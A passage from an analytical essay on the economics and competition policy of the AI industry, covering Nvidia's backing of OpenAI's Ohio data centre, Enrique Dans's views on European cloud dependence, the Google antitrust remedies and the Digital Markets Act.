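The final terms are much more modest than those discussed in July, when Axios reported talks about a $250 billion guarantee and separate financing for $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the news. The August announcements include no such chip financing.

Nvidia says the deal is not circular, because "OpenAI will pay the lease". That is a fair answer as far as cash is concerned, since Nvidia pays OpenAI nothing under the guarantee if all goes well. But Nvidia is using its credit to help a customer rent space for Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose a major buyer and owe SB Energy money at the same time. This is the kind of entanglement behind Dans's warning that OpenAI could become too big to fail.

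In his 2024 column, Dans compared AI with the dotcom boom, but he looked at the internet companies that succeeded rather than the companies that supplied the boom's equipment. Cisco, Nortel and Lucent had lent customers money to buy their network equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and makers of such equipment lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade, by Kahn's account. Nvidia is in a stronger position, since the cap on its Ohio guarantee is only slightly more than one quarter's revenue. About half of its data-centre business comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies, according to Estrada, though these can include companies that Nvidia has funded, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave.

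Analysts disagree about the wider danger. Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING told DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry, partly because the largest companies are financially strong. The BIS paper found that the failure of one firm could spread to others, especially in a more concentrated network. A single guarantee of this size probably wouldn't ruin Nvidia, but many such deals could fail at the same time if demand for compute fell.

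### The costs that fall on the public

In his July column *Centros de datos, contenidos y electricidad*, Dans (2026) argued that the public bears part of the cost of the race through tax breaks, cheap land, strained power grids and water supplies, and the unpaid use of writers' and publishers' work to train models. He gave no figure for the public's share. A data centre employs few people once it is built, he wrote, and most of the value goes to its owner. He didn't oppose data centres, but wanted companies to pay every cost they cause, including grid upgrades and emissions, and to disclose what they consume.

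OpenAI's plans for the Ohio campus address some of Dans's concerns. The company has promised that SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines the site needs, without passing the cost on to other electricity customers, and that the cooling system will reuse its water. OpenAI's own forecast supports Dans on jobs, with 35,000 during construction but only 2,500 in the long term at a site of about 8 gigawatts. Some of the campus is on federal land, and its expansion relies partly on new gas-fired power, so questions about public support and emissions remain.

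*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) proposes that, instead of judging public support by promised investment or jobs, governments should ask whether the project would have gone ahead without help, what the area gains, what public money is at risk and who pays for the infrastructure in the long run. Subsidies can also intensify the spending race. In the example above, if taxpayers covered $20 billion of the cost of heavy building, the larger builder would need only about 57% of the profits for the dilemma to arise, down from 63%. Dans discussed subsidies and over-investment in separate columns, but his arguments about them support each other.

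### Concentration or competition

Few companies can afford to take part. Advisor Perspectives (2026) compares the technology companies with 21 large American firms, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors as well as Exxon Mobil, Intel and Walmart. Those 21 were projected to spend $180 billion together in 2026, less than Amazon alone plans to spend. Start-ups also pay more to borrow. Kahn reported that they had often paid as much as 15% on loans for data centres, against 6–9% for an established company such as Microsoft. At 15%, a start-up would pay $600–900 million more a year in interest on a $10 billion loan. Nvidia's backing can narrow that gap, which gives Nvidia some influence over which companies can compete.

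There is also good evidence of rivalry. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital described the cloud business as a "ruthless oligopoly with intense competition", in which Microsoft and Amazon are each pushed to respond when the other spends more. BIS economists found that such rivalry reduces the sector's total payoff after investment costs and could make it negative, Fortune (2026) reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of large language models, expects margins as thin as those of airlines, according to another Fortune article (2026). Spending has not slowed yet. The four largest companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft did cut its plan for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because outside capacity was delivered late.

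A few companies are therefore competing hard in a market that almost nobody else can afford to enter. So far Nvidia has been the clearest winner, with a profit margin that Axios put at 75%. Customers may benefit too if the new capacity makes compute cheaper. But the rivalry may not last. The BIS paper warns that a bust could force indebted companies to sell specialised equipment at a loss, and the most likely buyers would be the companies with the most cash, probably including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

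## Dependence on American cloud companies and what Dans wants governments to do

European companies rent most of their cloud capacity from the same three American providers. In *Europa quiere soberanía tecnológica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro* ("Europe wants technological sovereignty… but keeps renting its future"), published on 1 April 2026, Dans (2026) wrote that Europe depends on the United States in practically every critical layer of its digital economy, from the cloud and advanced chips to operating systems and AI tools. He added that even products with a European label often run on non-European infrastructure.

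Dans held European buyers partly responsible. Large companies hire American clouds because they are often better, cheaper and easier to scale. Start-ups build on the APIs of OpenAI or Google because they work. Governments keep sensitive data on systems that ultimately fall under American law, which in his view guarantees nothing. Enthusiasm for European alternatives tends to fade when costs, lack of scale or bureaucracy appear. He concluded that Europe wants independence without giving up the comfort of dependence. His example was Spain, which talks of leading southern Europe in AI but celebrates when foreign companies build data centres there.

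### How deep the dependence goes

The column gives no figures, but market estimates support its argument. Synergy Research Group, which tracks spending on cloud services, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European market. European providers held 15%, down from 29% in 2017, though their share had been steady since 2022. Worldwide, the three American companies held a little over 60%, with roughly 30% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. The worldwide total includes China, where Chinese providers lead.

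Comfort only partly explains this dependence. Britain's CMA, in a separate investigation of cloud services, found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, and that technical incompatibilities and charges for moving data out made it hard to leave. A company that chose Amazon ten years ago for its low prices may stay because moving is expensive. Dans explains the original choice well but leaves out lock-in, which is odd because it was central to his case against OpenAI five months earlier.

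Silva (2025) examined AI developers' dependence more directly than cloud shares do in *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO. She analysed the value chains (the businesses that turn inputs such as chips and computing into a product for customers) of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. She concluded that the start-ups depend heavily on Big Tech, and named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia as the race's real winners. Politicians and the press, however, often treat companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral as national champions that could challenge those four companies.

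That finding is credible, but selecting start-ups by valuation favours those that need the most compute, and they are not typical of the European firms Dans had in mind. Dependence on Big Tech as a group also doesn't mean that any one supplier can dictate terms. OpenAI, for example, still needs a cloud provider but can now sell its models on any cloud.

Anthropic is in a similar position. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast. It buys from several suppliers, including Amazon and Google, and those that build capacity for it come to depend on its payments. The commitments therefore show how much a leading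 developer needs outside compute, but not that it is locked in to one provider.

### Less dependence without self-sufficiency

Dans wanted Europe to reduce its critical vulnerabilities and gain more power to make its own decisions. He called complete technological self-sufficiency unrealistic and probably undesirable, because interdependence is part of how the world economy works. He wrote that copying everything the American companies do would make no sense, so Europe should pick areas where it has or could develop an advantage. He suggested certain industrial uses of AI, public digital infrastructure, open standards, and models that take better account of privacy and transparency.

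He also argued that rules cannot replace industry. For years Europe had relied on the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies adopt European rules so they can sell there. Dans thought this had partly worked, for example on privacy, but he feared that Europe would end up writing rules for technologies that others developed. He thought it would have to take risks, accept failures and back European companies with global ambitions.

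The scale of American capital expenditure is a good reason for this selective approach, and a European rival that tried to match that spending would still have to buy many of its chips from Nvidia. Open standards cost far less and directly address the difficulty of leaving a supplier, but they work only if the large providers support them, which is partly a matter for law. From January 2027, for instance, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud provider.

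The column is less clear about which vulnerabilities are critical. One reasonable test is whether a service could continue if an American provider withdrew or a court demanded the data. Hospital records would count as critical under that test, but a shop's marketing chatbot would not, since the shop could replace it within days. Dans's wish for European champions is also in tension with his dislike of concentrated power. A European cloud giant would be subject to European law, but its customers could be just as locked in.

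### What he asks of the authorities

Dans has criticized Google's conduct more sharply than he has addressed what to do about it. In *El poder corrompe… también a Google* ("Power corrupts… Google too"), published during the American trial over Google's search engine, Dans (2023) called the fines regulators had already imposed on the company very justified. His main accusation was that Google secretly added brand names to people's searches to produce more commercial results. Wired had published the same claim in an opinion article that week, and withdrew the article two days after his column appeared. The only response Dans announced was that he would try every alternative search engine he could.

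According to summaries of his podcast, Dans has also criticised the remedies Google proposed in court and a judge's refusal to revisit the company's past acquisitions. If they are accurate, this is his most specific position on competition law. In *Aranceles y venganza*, an April 2025 column on Donald Trump's tariffs, Dans (2025) wrote that France's response might lead to European control over data and what large companies do with it, though he offered this more as a forecast than a proposal.

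His demands broadened as AI companies grew. In November 2025 he wanted AI to be distributed as well as controlled. The following month, when Time magazine named the "architects" of AI its people of the year, Dans (2025) replied with *No, esos no son los "arquitectos" de la inteligencia artificial* ("No, those are not the 'architects' of artificial intelligence"). He objected to the concentration of technological power in a few unelected executives and complained that regulators too often acted as spectators. He wrote that AI needed fewer heroes and more institutions able to set limits and protect rights, but he did not name an institution or say what powers it should have.

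By April 2026, Dans was also asking who would receive the gains from AI. He found some of OpenAI's proposals reasonable on paper, including a public wealth fund to share the proceeds of AI-driven growth and trials of a four-day week. He distrusted them because they came from companies whose influence was growing much faster than any effective democratic control. He wanted governments to redistribute the benefits of automation instead of preserving tedious jobs, but he didn't say which taxes or payments they should use.

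Dans's most concrete demands concern the draft AI Act and what data-centre owners should pay for and disclose. These demands lie outside competition law, and a legislator could turn them into rules fairly directly. His call for "institutions able to set limits" is less specific. It could mean compulsory audits before a model's release, a cap on the stake a cloud provider may hold in a developer, or a duty to let customers move their data. These policies have different drawbacks and would restrain different companies, and Dans has not chosen between them.

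### How the Google cases ended

The Google cases are the best recent evidence of what courts will do to technology companies they find have broken competition law. Google had paid billions to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla to make its search engine the default (Phenomenal World, 2024). In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist and had acted unlawfully to remain one (US Department of Justice, 2025).

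The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser immediately and, under certain conditions, the Android operating system. Mehta refused both in September 2025 because these were assets Google "did not use to effect any illegal restraints", as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies*. He instead banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome and some other products, including the AI assistant Gemini, and ordered Google to share certain search-index and user-interaction data, as *No Trust in Antitrust* summarises. Google can still pay to be the default if the contract is not exclusive.

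A second case concerned the technology used to sell advertising space on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, one for the software publishers use to manage their advertising space and one for the exchanges that auction it. She also found that Google had tied its products in the two markets together, according to the law firm Fenwick. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the government had also challenged Google's acquisitions, but that Google said the court found deals such as its purchase of DoubleClick did not harm competition.

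Courts are generally reluctant to undo old deals. In November 2025 another federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to reverse Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Reversing acquisitions would also leave out much of what large companies now do. Shaxson and Rock, in research for Harvard's Kennedy School, found that Google's acquisitions had declined while its minority investments, which give it a stake without control, rose from 20 in 2010 to 743 in 2022 and stood at 608 in 2024. Many of these stakes are probably harmless, but the Microsoft–OpenAI reviews showed that merger rules are hard to apply to them.

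In September 2026, Brinkema also refused to break up Google. She called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026) describes the remedies in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Publishers that use Google's software will no longer have to use Google's exchange to reach its advertisers, and the software must work with rival exchanges as it does with Google's own. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government requested, and it omits almost all the protections against retaliation that the government wanted.

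Both judges took into account that AI might bring competition or disruption. Montoya thinks Mehta has since been proved wrong about search, where AI has strengthened Google. Investors evidently did not fear Mehta's remedies, as Alphabet's shares rose 45% in the year after his ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Enthusiasm for Alphabet's AI products surely explains part of the rise.

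Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Mehta was right to fit the remedy to the offence and refuse to break up Google. Public Knowledge's *Google Search Remedies* calls the refusal the court's biggest mistake, because Chrome and Android are critical routes to users. Melamed has the better legal argument, since Google broke the law through its contracts and not by owning a browser. But Public Knowledge's point about Chrome and Android matters most for AI, because Google can also use them to put Gemini in front of people who never chose it.

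Neither case is over. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want an appeals court to stop Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google has also appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government sued. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

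### What the Digital Markets Act reaches

The European Union wrote its Digital Markets Act partly to avoid such delays. The law imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", large companies that control important routes between businesses and customers. The European Commission does not have to prove that these companies abused a dominant position. Dans cited the law in April 2026 as one of Europe's attempts to limit Big Tech's power.

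Cloud computing is on the law's list of services, but the usual test for a gatekeeper includes having 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. That test suits social networks better than clouds, whose customers are mostly businesses and whose end users may not know they are using them. In November 2025, when no cloud service had gatekeeper status, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should have it anyway. It also began to examine whether the law's existing duties suit cloud services. The Commission aimed to decide on the two companies within about a year. New gatekeepers have six months to comply, so if it designated them on that timetable, the duties would bind them from around May 2027.

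The law has no separate category for AI models, but it can apply to AI through services that already have gatekeeper status. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot developers can obtain Google's search data. So far, the law has addressed Google's distribution advantage more directly than the dependence on American clouds that Dans described.

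### The argument over early intervention

Some scholars think governments should leave the market for AI models alone for now. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea that AI will inevitably end up in the hands of one company. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. AI seems to fit this description because training a model costs a lot, while answering one more question costs little, so two competitors pay for training twice.

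Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor doesn't have to train the best model in the world. A model's performance improves with compute according to a power law, which means that each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute used so far. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then have an error only about 12% higher. Algorithms also improve, so companies can soon match last year's best model cheaply. (A small difference in average error can still separate a model that completes a difficult task from one that doesn't.)

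They also doubt that a large user base will protect the leaders, because recent progress depends less on users' data than on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and is rewarded for correct answers. They argue that temporary profits encourage innovation, provided that followers soon compete those profits away. Even if a natural monopoly emerged, they might advise doing "nothing, at least for now".

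The short lag of open-weight models supports their argument about competition between models. But they exclude chips and cloud services from their analysis and concede in a footnote that these markets look substantially more concentrated. Their essay is therefore a good answer to Dans's fear in 2023 that a few companies would own all the useful algorithms, but it does little to answer his complaint about the cloud.

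Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees cloud companies' deals with AI developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the cloud company supplies money and compute and the developer supplies expertise. He argues that no single deal shuts rivals out, because most developers work with several providers, and that the investments help new developers enter the market. He compares regulators who act before any harm is visible to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

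Barnett also points out that leaders in digital markets have often fallen suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. Microsoft's exclusive rights ended in April 2026, a month after his article came out, which supports his view of the deals. His smartphone example is less reassuring, because Apple and Google, which began displacing Nokia and BlackBerry in 2007, still control the two main smartphone systems almost two decades later.

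The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of Big Tech, argues nearly the opposite. Developers need compute for every model they train and every answer they sell, so cloud owners profit whichever developer wins. Cloud owners control the supply if compute stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, each answer costs less to provide and customers ask for more. Microsoft and Google can also put AI into software that people already use, so cheaper models may strengthen them. Even CoreWeave, which presents itself as an alternative cloud provider, depended heavily on business from Microsoft when it went public in 2025.

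AI Now is persuasive about the advantage of owning several layers, but it overstates that advantage in writing that "the house always wins", because the cloud companies would lose much of what they are spending on chips if demand fell short. Anthropic's revenue has also since undercut AI Now's description of AI as a technology with little demand. AI Now's argument about the cloud still holds, though, because a fall in demand would hurt smaller providers first.

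The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for cloud services and distribution than for models. Rules that make it easier to change provider would do little harm if competition turned out healthy, and would be hard to add once customers had built their systems around one supplier. A forced break-up is much more likely to be a mistake, and American courts have been reluctant to order one.

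Public investment is harder to judge. Goldstein and Salib expect a state-funded rival to the leading developers to struggle, because it would compete for the same scarce chips and engineers. But they would support a public project with a specific goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. A state-backed copy of ChatGPT would not meet that condition, but the public digital infrastructure Dans wants could, if governments chose services that Europe needs and companies neglect.
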